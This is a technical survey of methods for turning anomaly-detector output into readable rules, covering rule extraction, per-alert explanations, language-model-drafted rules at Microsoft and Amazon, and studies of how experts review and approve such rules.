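The alternative is to write rules for what is normal. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a method that does this using only normal records and the ability to run the detector. The method first divides the data, because a single rule could not describe the normal behaviour of, say, a server that handles both web pages and email.

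1. Build a tree that splits the normal records into groups with similar detector scores. It works like the tree above, except that *p* in the Gini index is the average score in a group.
2. Within each group, find the lowest and highest value of each variable among the records that the detector calls normal. These limits form a box.
3. Push each side of the box outwards. The software creates points just outside that side, runs the detector on them and keeps the ones that look least normal. It then moves in the direction in which the score falls, and repeats.
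4. Stop when the detector flags a point, and set the new limit there. If the score barely changes however far the points move, the variable has no real influence and gets no new limit.
5. Combine the tree's conditions with the limits for each group. The software flags any record that matches none of the resulting rules.

For example, a group of quiet cells might have uplink traffic between 30 and 52 GB. A rule with those limits would flag a cell with 53 GB, although the detector might accept anything up to 61 GB. Step 3 finds the detector's higher limit.

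*Ano2Rule*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes a successor that uses the same procedure and also explains single alerts. It calls the extracted rules an "allowlist". These rules describe normal data, which changes the expert's job. A rule for a known fault can be linked to a response, such as a repair ticket, but misses any fault that nobody has described yet. Rules for normal data catch new kinds of fault, but every alert reports only that nothing matched, so somebody still has to work out what happened.

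Both papers compare the method with five earlier ones, using four kinds of detector on four public collections of network traffic with labelled attacks. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal records, and flags those it rebuilds badly. A variational autoencoder is a probabilistic version of this. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data. An isolation forest counts random cuts, as Deng and Brown's isolation score does. The table gives the fidelity of the extracted rules on two of the four collections.

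| Traffic data | Detector | EGDT tree | Trustee tree | Rules for normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Autoencoder | 53% | 49% | 98% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Variational autoencoder | 14% | 16% | 96% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | One-class SVM | 92% | 54% | 93% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Isolation forest | 97% | 45% | 100% |
| CIC-IoT | Autoencoder | 90% | 89% | 93% |
| CIC-IoT | Variational autoencoder | 95% | 96% | 93% |
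| CIC-IoT | One-class SVM | 91% | 7% | 97% |
| CIC-IoT | Isolation forest | 89% | 11% | 89% |

The 2023 paper covers three of the datasets, and its method had the highest fidelity in all 12 combinations of dataset and detector. The method's lead is much smaller on CIC-IoT, which the later paper added. A surrogate tree agreed with the detector slightly more often in two of the four cases there, although the rules for normal data caught more attacks in both. The text of *Ano2Rule* puts every fidelity score above 95%, but 5 of the 16 scores in its results are lower.

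The scores also depend heavily on the mix of records in the test. On CIC-IoT, an older rule extractor flagged nothing when it imitated the autoencoder, but its fidelity was still 89%, so the autoencoder must have flagged about 11% of the test records. The extractor also flagged nothing when it imitated the isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017. Its fidelity there was 13%, so the isolation forest must have flagged about 87%. Neither test resembles a network in which 20 records in a million come from an attack.

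At least one of the published numbers must also be wrong. For the one-class SVM on CIC-IDS2017, Trustee's rules and the rules for normal data are both reported to catch every attack with no false alarms. Two rule sets that are always right always agree with each other, so they should have the same fidelity, but the table gives 54% and 93%.

Contaminated training data can also degrade the rules. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the training records, most scores changed little, but the rules' fidelity to the isolation forest fell from 99% to 77% with 5% noise and to 51% with 10%.

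To show that the rules make sense, Li and colleagues list the conditions that particular attacks break. In a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a machine with traffic, the average packet size was 57, where the rule for normal traffic requires more than 102, and connections lasted about a thousandth of a second, where the rule requires more than 12. These values make sense because an attacker flooding a machine sends many small packets very quickly. But the researchers wrote these interpretations themselves. They consider a trial with security experts the best test of trust, but did not run one because it would need many participants. Experts would probably reject some of the examples in *Ano2Rule*. For instance, an attack that plants malicious scripts in web pages supposedly breaks a limit of 107,334 on the variance of packet sizes, but its value is 87,447, which is within the limit.

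*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules themselves as the detector, so the two cannot disagree. Fu and colleagues found that existing rule extractors built for security disagreed with their detectors on up to 7.17% of connections. Their neural network learns from normal traffic and turns each normal connection into a set of ranges. For example, a connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent becomes "average length 430 to 610 and 9 to 22 packets". Software then merges overlapping ranges without changing what they accept, and a standard intrusion detection program applies the result. A connection that matches no rule raises an alert, and the analyst sees which conditions of the nearest rule it broke. On six public datasets, the rules had F1 scores of at least 98.79%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real.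 The rule set for CIC-IDS2017, however, has 15,850 rules.

### Explaining one alert at a time and saving the answer

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, decided not to replace the detector with rules, because they expected any substitute to perform worse. Their software, designed for neural networks that detect attacks, explains one flagged record at a time by looking for the nearest record that the detector would accept. In simplified form, it chooses the record *x*\* that minimises

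distance between *x*\* and the flagged record + λ × (number of variables that differ),

provided that the detector calls *x*\* normal. A higher λ gives a shorter explanation. The search starts at the flagged record, changes its values in the direction that makes them look more normal, keeps only the most effective changes, and repeats up to 20 times.

For the faulty cell with 8% handover failures and 12 GB of uplink traffic, the nearest normal record might have 3% failures, 30 GB of uplink traffic and the same downlink traffic. The explanation would then be "failures should have been 3% and uplink 30 GB", which an engineer can dispute more easily than a bar chart.

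The other half of DeepAID, the Distiller, saves the expert's decisions as rules, each pairing an explanation with the label the expert gave it, such as "scanning". To recognise similar cases later, it divides each variable's range into 20 intervals and links the intervals in the explanation to the label. In Han and colleagues' small example, each explanation has three differences. An alert that shares one of the three with a case labelled "scanning" matches that label with a score of 0.33. After the expert labels this second alert "port scan", each alert matches its own label with a score of 0.83, because the shared difference now counts half toward each label.

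Han and colleagues tested the Distiller with 200 examples of each type of attack. Dataset labels stood in for an expert's answers, so the results assume an expert who is never wrong. With explanations of 15 variables and five types of attack, the Distiller's average F1 on new data was 0.97, compared with 0.74 for a random forest and 0.84 for a small neural network trained on the same examples. After they marked ten false alarms as harmless, the share of normal records wrongly flagged by Kitsune, a network intrusion detector, fell from about 8% to between 0% and 2.2%, depending on the length of the explanations and the number of attack types. These 2021 results come from detectors of that time and traffic recorded for research.

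Some detectors already contain readable conditions. An isolation forest consists of many trees of random cuts. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) points out that in a related model, each path through a tree is easy to read but hundreds of them together are not. *ReForest* (Seo, Bang and colleagues, 2026) takes the few shortest paths that isolate a record, since a short path is a sign of a strong outlier. Software turns these paths into sentences, and a language model rates how suspicious the record is, from 0 to 10. The final score combines this rating with the forest's score, giving the language model more weight when the forest is uncertain.

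The results are mixed. On loan defaults, F1 rose from 0.29 with the forest alone to 0.34. On blood tests for hepatitis C, it rose from 0.66 to 0.68, but repeated runs varied by about 0.08, so the difference may be due to chance. On home equity loans, an autoencoder was clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.28. The language model rated only 15% to 20% of the records. That keeps the number of ratings small for a dataset of a few thousand, but a million records would still need at least 150,000 ratings.

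The paths are also weak evidence for any particular threshold, because the forest chooses its cuts at random. One tree may isolate a cell with "failures above 5.3%" and another with "failures above 7.1%", and an engineer should not adopt either number as a limit. The paths show which variables made a record easy to isolate, but someone has to choose sensible thresholds before the paths can serve as rules.

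### What short rules cost

Rules with fewer conditions usually match the detector less closely. In the decision tree example, a tree limited to one question would flag nothing, because the detector flags only 18 of the 50 records with high failures and each leaf takes the majority label.

The methods with high fidelity produce many long rules. Li and colleagues got their best results with a tree 15 levels deep, which allows up to 15 conditions per path and up to 32,768 groups. The box for each group then has an upper and a lower limit for every variable, or 160 limits in data with 80 variables. The examples in the paper are readable because they show only the two or three conditions that an attack broke. This helps an analyst checking an alert, but someone approving the rules before they go live has to read every rule in full. At one minute per rule, the 15,850 rules from *IDSForge* would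 take about 33 working days.

López-Riobóo Botana, Eiras-Franco and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Method for Anomaly Detection on Mixed Numerical and Categorical Spaces*, let the user set the price of complexity directly. Their surrogate tree predicts how the detector ranks each record, and they choose the tree with the highest

quality = −(variance of the ranks within the leaves) − λ × (variables needed to describe each leaf, added over all leaves).

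Quality is always negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose a small tree has a variance of 0.010 and needs 8 variables in total, and a large one has a variance of 0.004 and needs 48. The large tree scores better when λ is 0.0001 (−0.0088 against −0.0108), but the small tree scores better when λ is 0.001 (−0.018 against −0.052). The user has to choose λ, because the right value depends on how much time the experts have.

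More detail does not always help. In *DeepAID*, longer explanations were better at recognising new examples of known attacks, with average F1 across ten types of attack rising from 0.78 with 5 variables to 0.87 with 15. But the software also filtered false alarms less well, and they rose from 0.02% to 2.2% of normal records, because longer explanations are more likely to share features with a case that has a different label. In Seo and colleagues' tests on the hepatitis data, F1 rose from 0.67 with one path to 0.73 with four, then fell to 0.69 with five.

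Another drawback of decision trees is that a small change in the data can change every rule when the tree is rebuilt. Suppose handover failures and dropped calls usually rise together. The question about failures puts 50 records on the "yes" side and the question about dropped calls puts 51 there, with the same 18 flagged records in each. The question about failures is slightly better, so it goes at the top of the tree. Next month the data include two more harmless records with high failures, which raises its count to 52, so the question about dropped calls goes at the top instead. Every rule in the new tree now starts with a different variable, and the later questions change as well. Fidelity may be almost identical, but an engineer who approved ten rules last month may not recognise any rule in the new tree and has no easy way to transfer the approvals.

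### How people cope with long rules

Most of the evidence about readers is from before 2022 and concerns rules for sorting things into categories, not rules from anomaly detectors. It shows that the size of rules affects how quickly people can use them. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students used rule sets from several methods to classify two cases. The most compact rule sets took less than half as long to understand and use as those from two older methods, CBA and Ripper, and the students' answers with them were among the most accurate. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports pilot studies in which the number of lines and the length of the conclusion affected response time, but joining conditions with "and" rather than "or" made no significant difference. In the same pilots, time limits made people much less accurate because they answered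 as time ran out instead of leaving a question blank. Analysts with long queues of alerts face similar time pressure.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises further experiments. In one, rule size and repeated terms affected readers' speed, accuracy and confidence. In another, readers were faster and more accurate with independent "if-then" rules than with "if-then-else" lists, in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did. The students in the 2017 experiment also did worst with an ordered list. These results support using rules that an expert can judge one at a time.

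Comparing several rules is harder than reading one. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people aged 22 to 30 used a visual table of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, to answer questions about a neural network. Their answers were mostly correct, and they finished 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average, but they took longer on tasks that required searching and comparing several rules. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at once.

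People do not necessarily prefer short rules, though. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which crowd workers chose the more plausible of two rules. Longer rules were never rated significantly less plausible, and workers clearly preferred them on two of the datasets, about the quality of things and about mushrooms. An expert might therefore approve a long rule because the extra conditions make it sound well founded, even though each added condition may only make the rule fit fewer cases. The crowd workers were not engineers or analysts judging rules about their own systems. Such experts already know the variables and may cope better with long rules, but they have less time.

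### Faithful to a detector that is wrong

A rule set can have perfect fidelity to the detector and still be useless, because it reproduces the detector's mistakes. For example, if a detector wrongly flags every match evening at the stadium, a surrogate tree will produce the rule "flag when failures and active users are both high", and every alert from that rule will be a false alarm.

A detector can also give correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In an example from Li and colleagues, one machine in a research network launches all the denial-of-service attacks and other machines produce the normal traffic. A detector trained on this data may learn the attacker's address instead of its behaviour. It will then do very well in tests on the same data but fail when an attack comes from another machine. Fidelity can't reveal this, and neither can coverage or purity if the test records come from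 the same network. A security analyst who reads a rule about a particular address might notice something odd. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues add that the links a surrogate finds between variables and verdicts are correlations, so a rule doesn't prove what caused an alert.

Fidelity is still worth measuring, because an expert who finds a mistake in an unfaithful rule learns nothing about the detector. But coverage and purity also have to be measured, on cases that people have already judged. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) likewise concludes that a detector's performance, the structure of its explanations and their fidelity are separate properties that each need monitoring.

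Han and colleagues used explanations to find a mistake in Kitsune. Some of its false alarms had extremely high scores, and the explanations showed that a few variables were responsible. One was a correlation coefficient, which can only be between −1 and 1, but its value was about 10²⁸. Kitsune's code approximated these variables. When Han and colleagues calculated them exactly, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while the number of attacks caught fell by only 0.17%. The error was easy to see because the value was impossible, but if the approximation had given 0.8 instead of 0.6, the explanation would have looked reasonable.

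## Drafting rules with language models

Rules extracted from a detector repeat its mistakes, and a detector usually has no information about what the business wants. For example, it may flag a product that suddenly stops running out of stock, although the company is pleased with the change. An expert can explain this in one sentence. A *language model* (a program such as Claude or ChatGPT that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code) can use that sentence and the data to draft a rule.

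### Why the model does not do the live checks

A language model could also judge every new record itself, but its answers vary between runs. An engineer investigating an alarm needs to be able to repeat the check and get the same result. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ARGOS*, ran an earlier system of this kind ten times on the same series of measurements, which contained three anomalies. No two runs gave the same answer. Four found part of one anomaly, and a majority vote would have found nothing. Zhang and Jain (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, report that newer models used at Amazon also did not fully reproduce their own verdicts.

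The other obstacle is speed. In Zhang and Jain's test, Claude Sonnet 4 took 18,234 seconds, about five hours, to check 10,000 products, while fixed rules took 4.27 seconds. Amazon checks hundreds of millions of products every week. At those speeds, 100 million products would take Sonnet 4 nearly six years and the rules about 12 hours.

Both teams therefore use the language model only beforehand, to write rules as ordinary code. The code always gives the same answer for the same input and takes little compute, and engineers can read and edit it before deploying it.

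### How Argos writes and corrects rules

Argos, a system from Microsoft and the University of Washington, monitors cloud computing equipment. Gu and colleagues give an example of a fault that is hard to write a rule for in advance. A job running on 256 graphics chips hung, and the chips waited for one another at full utilisation. Because full utilisation normally looks healthy, the hand-written rules raised no alarm, and a person stopped the job half an hour later. Engineers then had to add a rule to flag chips that stay at 100% for more than 15 minutes, because usage in a healthy job goes up and down.

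Argos needs data in which the anomalies are already marked. It drafts rules in repeated rounds:

1. Give the language model a stretch of marked data and a template for a short Python program. The model describes normal and abnormal behaviour in comments, then writes code to match.
2. Run the code on dummy data. If it crashes, return the error message to the model and ask for a repair.
3. Test the rule on marked data kept aside for the purpose. If it does worse than the previous version, show the model both versions and the cases that only the older one got right, and ask for a revision. If revision fails, go back to the older version.
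4. Produce several candidates in each round (five in the tests) and start the next round from the best.

The corrections matter more than the first draft. Gu and colleagues asked a language model for 50 rules per series, without corrections, using measurements from five internet companies. Of these rules, 4.8% had syntax errors, and the rest had an average F1 of 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best neural network.

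Argos can also work alongside an existing detector instead of replacing it. The model writes one set of rules from anomalies that the detector missed and another from its false alarms. If the detector doesn't flag a record but a missed-anomaly rule matches it, Argos raises an alarm. If the detector flags a record but the false-alarm rules classify it as normal, Argos drops the alarm, much as a whitelist would. The table shows F1 scores for both versions.

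| Data | Best earlier detector | Argos rules alone | Rules plus detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements from five internet companies | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Yahoo collection of real and synthetic series | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft hardware for training AI | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

The rules alone had better averages than any earlier detector, but they did worse on five individual series or groups of series. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Nothing got worse when the existing detector was included, so an organisation with a well-tuned detector has good reason to keep it.

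The scores somewhat overstate how well the rules perform, though. Gu and colleagues trained the rules five times for each series and reported the best result, whereas they chose the settings of the competing neural networks on training data. An operator can't know in advance which of five attempts will do best on next month's data. F1 also depends on the counting method. Gu and colleagues show that a single set of predictions can score 0.36, 0.57, 0.80 or 1.00 under four methods in use, so their scores are not comparable with those from papers that count differently.

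One published rule shows why an engineer would have to check the code as well as its comments. The existing detector had found only one of three anomalies in a series. The model's new rule flags any jump of more than 4,000 between neighbouring readings, and any long run of readings below 2,000 or above 15,000. It found one of the two missed anomalies. A comment in the code defines a long run as "more than 10 consecutive points", but the code also flags a run of exactly 10. The difference is harmless here, but an expert who reads only the comments would approve a slightly different rule from the one that will run.

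Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded. At the prices of the time, 50 rounds cost less than $10.

### How Amazon's system works

Few organisations have thousands of labelled anomalies, so Zhang and Jain had language models make the labels too. The data are weekly stock-health figures for individual products. The exact measure is confidential, but a high value usually indicates a problem.

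1. Draw each product's figures as a chart and give it to several language models from different companies, with a written explanation of what counts as a problem. Each model returns a verdict and a reason.
2. Ask every model several times and take its majority answer. Keep the label only if all the models agree.
3. Have experts review samples of the labels, look for systematic mistakes and rewrite the *prompt*, the instructions that the models receive.
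4. Give a model the reasons from step 1, along with statistics on normal and anomalous products, and have it write a first set of rules.
5. Test the rules against the labels. If they miss too many anomalies, ask the model to loosen them, and if they raise too many false alarms, ask it to tighten them. The model also sees the history of earlier attempts.
6. Repeat the process to get several rule sets, and keep the one that does best on labelled data held back from training.

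A model then sorts the finished rules into named categories. "Critical Stock-Out Crisis", for example, covers any value of at least 80, and any value of at least 50 that is more than ten times the previous week's. An expert can disagree with the threshold of 80 more easily than with a neural network.

Zhang and Jain tested the rules on 10,000 products, 892 of them labelled as anomalies. Recall is another name for coverage, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies. The numbers of missed anomalies and false alarms can be calculated from the published percentages.

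| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed | False alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing isolation forest | 83.95% | 80.03% | 81.94% | 143 | 187 | 1,250 |
| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 90.02% | 72.02% | 79.93% | 89 | 312 | 426 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging each chart | 94.96% | 97.02% | 95.98% | 45 | 26 | 18,234 |
| Drafted rules | 91.03% | 93.01% | 92.01% | 80 | 61 | 4.27 |

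The rules raised a third as many false alarms as the isolation forest and missed fewer anomalies. But the forest was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Amazon designed it for whole product categories, whose figures are much steadier than those of a single product.

Zhang and Jain also compared the rules with two standard classifiers trained on the same labels, XGBoost and random forest, both of which combine many decision trees. They ran five evaluations, moving a 53-week window forward one week at a time. One of the weeks included a holiday, when demand jumped for many products at once. The classifiers did worse that week, and the rules held up better. Zhang and Jain attribute this to the classifiers' sensitivity to how common anomalies are. A rule such as "flag any value of at least 80" is not affected by demand for other products. The explanation makes sense, but the evidence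 is one holiday, shown in a chart without figures. Demand also returns to normal after a holiday, so the test provides little evidence about concept drift.

Ordinary software can also write rules from labelled data, and language models do not always improve on it. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a language model proposed better weekly fraud rules than several classical methods. One search that looked only for high precision produced rules so narrow that they caught almost nothing. In *RAD* (2026), using a language model to refine rules from a random forest improved them on one dataset but made little difference on two others. The model's advantage may be greatest where the data contain few examples. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses a language model to suggest kinds of fraud from general knowledge, because a method that learns from a small sample can find only patterns already in it.

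### When models write the answer key

Language models labelled the products in Amazon's 10,000-product test and experts reviewed the labels, as with the training data. That helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4 has the best scores. Zhang and Jain gave it the same input as during labelling, so its 95.98% largely measures how often a model repeats the kind of verdicts that were used as correct answers. The rules' 92.01% also partly measures how well they imitate the models, so it is closer to a fidelity score than it looks. The isolation forest had no such advantage, so part of the ten-point gap may come from the labels.

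Keeping only unanimous labels also removes difficult cases. Zhang and Jain found that the models disagreed most on borderline products. If the test set excluded those products, as the labelling procedure implies, it is easier than live use, where the rules are applied to every product.

Unanimity among models is weak evidence because their mistakes overlap. If three models each mislabelled 5% of products independently, all three would be wrong about only one product in 8,000. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine were worth about two independent judges. Agreement among repeated answers from one model is also weak evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question on a graduate-level science test. The most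 consistent model mostly agreed with itself on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

Amazon reduced the overlap in the models' errors by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more mistakes, but so do more accurate models, so newer models will not necessarily solve the problem. The bigger weakness is probably that every model at Amazon received the same chart and prompt. If the prompt leaves out a planned promotion, none of the models can account for it, and they may all agree on the wrong answer.

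Unanimous labels can still miss many cases. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for financial thresholds in loan agreements, and other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. These readers confirmed a threshold in 138 of the 140 sampled filings where all four systems had found one, but they also found a threshold in about 5% of the filings where all four had found none. Those misses added up to an estimated one in eight of all the filings with a threshold. If Amazon's labels missed one anomaly in eight and the rules missed the same ones, the rules' true recall would be about 80%, not 91%. The study's estimate of misses may be too low, because the readers were also language models.

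Agreement among models is better evidence that a label is correct on some tasks than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a unanimous panel of four models was right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, but only 77% on graduate-level science. On a task closer to expert judgement, diagnosing why pupils fail in maths tutoring, *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that three models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with human labels. Zhang and Jain do not report how often an expert overruled a unanimous label, so it is unknown how reliable agreement is for Amazon's charts.

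An organisation that copies the method could, with little effort, check for mistakes among the products that the models unanimously called normal. Experts would label a random sample of these products without seeing the models' verdicts. If the models are wrong about 5% of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. If they are wrong about only 0.5%, the sample has to be about 600 for the same chance.

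Another option is to avoid model-made labels entirely. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had software insert artificial anomalies into the data, such as a sensor that freezes or a cycle at the wrong speed, and scored each draft of the detector by whether it found them. In about an hour and 100 drafts, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short program that ranked first more often on a standard benchmark than any other detector tested. The expert then has to choose the artificial anomalies, and the program may miss kinds that nobody thought to include. The program is also harder to read than Amazon's rules, because it reduces each stretch of data to 19 numbers about its rhythms and measures how far they are from normal. A programmer can audit that, but a stock manager could not easily approve it.

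### Where the expert still decides

Amazon's experts make their decisions early, when they write the prompt, review samples of the labels and set some fixed filters by hand. The models' disagreements help them see what they need to decide. In the first rounds, for example, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on products whose figure rose moderately after a long run of zeros, so the experts set a threshold for how large such a rise must be to count.

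After that, steps 4 to 6 run without human intervention, and editing the finished rules is optional. An expert can therefore influence every rule without reading any of them. The flagged products are also hard to check. The rules flagged about 873 of the 10,000 test products. At that rate they would flag 8.7 million a week for every 100 million products, although the real rate could be much lower if the test set contained more anomalies than usual.

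*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that instead brings in the expert at the end. It drafts rules to recognise web requests that exploit known software flaws. For each flaw, a language model writes five candidate rules and revises each up to five times. A candidate must classify at least eight of ten test requests correctly. Two errors are allowed because a model also wrote the tests and may have mislabelled some. A second model looks for faults in the remaining candidates, which are then compared with real web traffic. A security engineer reviews every rule that gets through. AWS limits how many flaws the system handles to avoid overwhelming the reviewers, so reading the drafts has become the bottleneck.

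The automatic fault-finder saves reviewers some work. In a test on 50 flaws, it cut the number of bad rules by 67% without losing good ones. But when Garg and colleagues compared its reasoning with that of human reviewers on nine rules, it missed limitations that the reviewers had noticed in three of them. It worked better when asked how likely a rule was to have a particular fault than when asked whether the rule was correct. Having the model rate each rule while writing it was useless, because the ratings were always between 0.7 and 0.9.

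### Plausible rules that are wrong

A rule that runs can still look for the wrong thing. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 100% of model-written rules for finding data errors would run, but their average F1 was 0.66.

Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked ten people with experience of intrusion detection to judge rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B. About 85% of the model's rules had valid syntax in one of the test networks, and the researchers had filtered out hallucinated rules before the study. The participants still gave only 37.5% of the rules a positive assessment, and in more than 70% of cases they said they would not deploy the rule as it stood.

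Many of the faults were hard to see without specialist knowledge. One rule was described as detecting password guessing against remote logins but matched file-sharing traffic. Another watched network port 22 for a program that runs on port 2222. A rule meant to catch an attack on file sharing was so general that it could have fired on many ordinary file transfers. Participants rated the effort of fixing the rules they rejected at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and one said an engineer would have to "research the vulnerability from the ground up" before starting. Drafts that need this much work save little time.

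Experience made a difference. The four participants with at least three years' experience rejected the rule in 11 of their 16 judgements, with high confidence. Across all ten participants, 70% rejected the rule for the simplest network, but 60% approved the one in the last scenario, which had far more information to check. The rules differed between scenarios, so the later ones may have been better. But Di Filippo and colleagues also found that people checked less deeply as the information grew, and some approvals probably came from reviewers who had missed the fault, even without any tendency to defer to AI advice.

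The study contacted 137 people, but only 17 responded, and the analysis covers ten of them, four of whom had only one year's experience. It used open models that newer ones have since overtaken, so 37.5% is probably too low for current models. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (Meng, Le and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and still found that human-written rules ranked above generated ones in every setting. Based on the overall scores, a human rule would win about 73% of comparisons with a rule from the best automatic method. This may overstate the gap, because the task descriptions came from the human rules. A model did the ranking, and three security experts who judged 270 of the pairs agreed with it about as often as with one another. None of these comparisons measured whether the rules caught attacks in live use.

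Testing a rule on labelled data can expose a fault that someone reading the rule would miss. In one example from *Trident* (2026), a language model classified a program as malware because of one suspicious behaviour. When the researchers wrote that behaviour as a rule and ran it on labelled programs, they found that a small but meaningful share of harmless programs did the same thing. They used this kind of test to filter 13,998 model-written rules, far more than a team of analysts could read.

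## Approving, changing or rejecting a proposed rule

A proposed rule has no effect until an expert decides what should happen when a case matches it, a decision called *appraisal*. In Isaac and Isaac's scheme at Ericsson, the expert can assign a response to the rule, split it, combine it with another rule or whitelist it.

### What the expert needs to see

In Isaac and Isaac's scheme, the count beside each condition helps the engineer choose a response. A pattern that appeared 40 times in two months probably deserves a standing procedure, while one that appeared once gives the engineer little to generalise from.

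An engineer has to check more cases than most people would guess. In the earlier example of 50 cases, 5 of which came from a fault, the engineer has to open 22 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the fault. Software could reduce the work by picking cases that differ from one another, such as the longest, the shortest and the one with the fewest active users.

The expert should also see the unflagged records that match a proposed rule's condition. These matches do little harm in the Ericsson scheme, because the software compares only flagged cases with the rules. But if a rule matches 40 flagged cases and 3,000 unflagged records, and the operator later runs it without the detector, the rule will raise 3,040 alarms instead of 40.

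ALARM, the toolkit that Ding and colleagues built for Capital One, adds each new rule to a database used to screen transactions directly. It therefore plots normal records next to the flagged ones and lets the analyst recalculate a rule's coverage and purity after every change.

### The four verdicts

The simplest verdict is to assign a response, such as an alarm, a repair ticket or an automatic action, and the expert can add a severity or a priority. Isaac and Isaac give the example of a power plant that reacts to an abnormal rise in pressure and temperature by cutting the fuel feed and starting to cool. Automatic actions need stronger evidence because a mistaken rule that cuts the fuel can stop the plant, while one that opens tickets wastes an engineer's time.

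Combining and splitting use a "don't care" entry, written x, which matches any code. Suppose, for illustration, that a phone network has these conditions, with codes for handover failures, uplink traffic and downlink traffic:

| Condition | Count |
|---|---|
| [1, −1, −1] | 40 |
| [1, −1, 0] | 12 |
| [1, −1, 1] | 3 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 20 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 25 |
| [0, −1, −1] | 10 |

An engineer decides that the first two conditions are the same fault, since downlink traffic is low in one and only just normal in the other. The combined rule is [1, −1, x]. It matches 55 cases instead of 52 because x also covers the three cases with high downlink traffic, which the engineer has not looked at. The software has to recount after every such change, and the engineer should check any cases the new rule adds.

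An engineer can split a condition that seems to contain two problems needing different responses. For example, the engineer might split [1, −1, −1] into [1, x, x], which goes to the radio team, and [x, −1, −1], which goes to the team that runs the cables. The new rules return to the list to be appraised separately, with counts of 100 and 50. The first rule matches the 25 busy evenings at the stadium, which the engineer may already have whitelisted. Isaac and Isaac do not specify which rule takes priority in such a conflict. One sensible policy is to apply the rule with the fewest x entries.

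A split of this kind can't separate crowds from faults with the same vector, because every case that matched the old rule matches both of the new ones. To tell them apart, the engineer has to add a condition by hand, such as a limit on the number of active users.

To whitelist a rule, the expert gives it an empty response.

### Why an unjudged condition should raise an alarm

When a flagged case matches no appraised rule, the Ericsson system takes a default action, normally raising an alarm, until an expert reviews the new condition.

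If the system raised no alarm until somebody had time to review a pattern, it would treat an unknown fault the same as a whitelisted pattern, and nobody would notice the mistake. A needless alarm takes a few minutes to review, and the verdict covers later cases of the same kind.

An alarm is worth raising if

*p* × cost of a missed fault > cost of checking,

where *p* is the chance that the case is a real fault. If a check costs $10 and a missed fault costs $2,000, the alarm pays for itself when more than one case in 200 is real. Even the detector in the first section, with only 1.8% of its alerts real, passes that test.

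Raising an alarm by default works only if experts appraise anomalies promptly. Otherwise, it produces too many alarms, which is the problem the rules are supposed to prevent. Isaac and Isaac estimate that a simple detector raising ten anomalies per cell per month would produce 30,000 across 3,000 cells, and operators told them that AI-based detectors add another 30%. At two minutes each, checking 39,000 anomalies would take 1,300 hours a month, or about eight engineers working full time.

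### Three fraud analysts at Capital One

Ding and colleagues tested ALARM with three professional fraud analysts at Capital One, where three of the five researchers also worked. The analysts specialised in card fraud, bank fraud and money laundering.

The study used two datasets. A neural network trained on Czech bank records generated the first, which had 1,000 normal records and three groups of 20 anomalies. The second was a sample of 374 real card transactions with one vendor during a wave of fraud, of which 82 were fraud or attempted fraud. Capital One already had a rule for these.

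On the simulated data, the analysts first wrote a rule with their own tools, mainly Excel, and then wrote one with ALARM, which suggested up to three candidate rules generated by x-PACS. Ding and colleagues report averages of about 8 minutes with the analysts' own tools and 6 with ALARM. The individual times are less clear:

| Analyst | Own tools | ALARM, first rule | ALARM, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
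| 1 | 8 min 7 s | 3 min 8 s | 4 min 48 s |
| 2 | 7 min 9 s | 2 min 37 s | 13 min 28 s |
| 3 | 5 min 30 s, then 8 min 32 s for a second rule | 14 min | none |

The 8-minute average appears to use the third analyst's second rule. With that analyst's first rule, the averages are 6.9 and 6.6 minutes, practically the same. Two analysts thought their first ALARM rules were too simple and spent more time on a second. The task order also favoured ALARM, because the analysts had already studied the same anomalies in Excel.

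Analysts wrote rules of similar quality with ALARM and with their own tools. With ALARM, each analyst's first rule caught 56% of the anomalies and flagged nothing else. With their own tools, they sometimes caught more, up to 78%, by joining two conditions with "or", which ALARM did not allow.

On the card data, the analysts spent about 6 minutes on average trying to improve Capital One's deployed rule. All three raised its purity. Coverage rose for one analyst, stayed the same for another and fell for the third.

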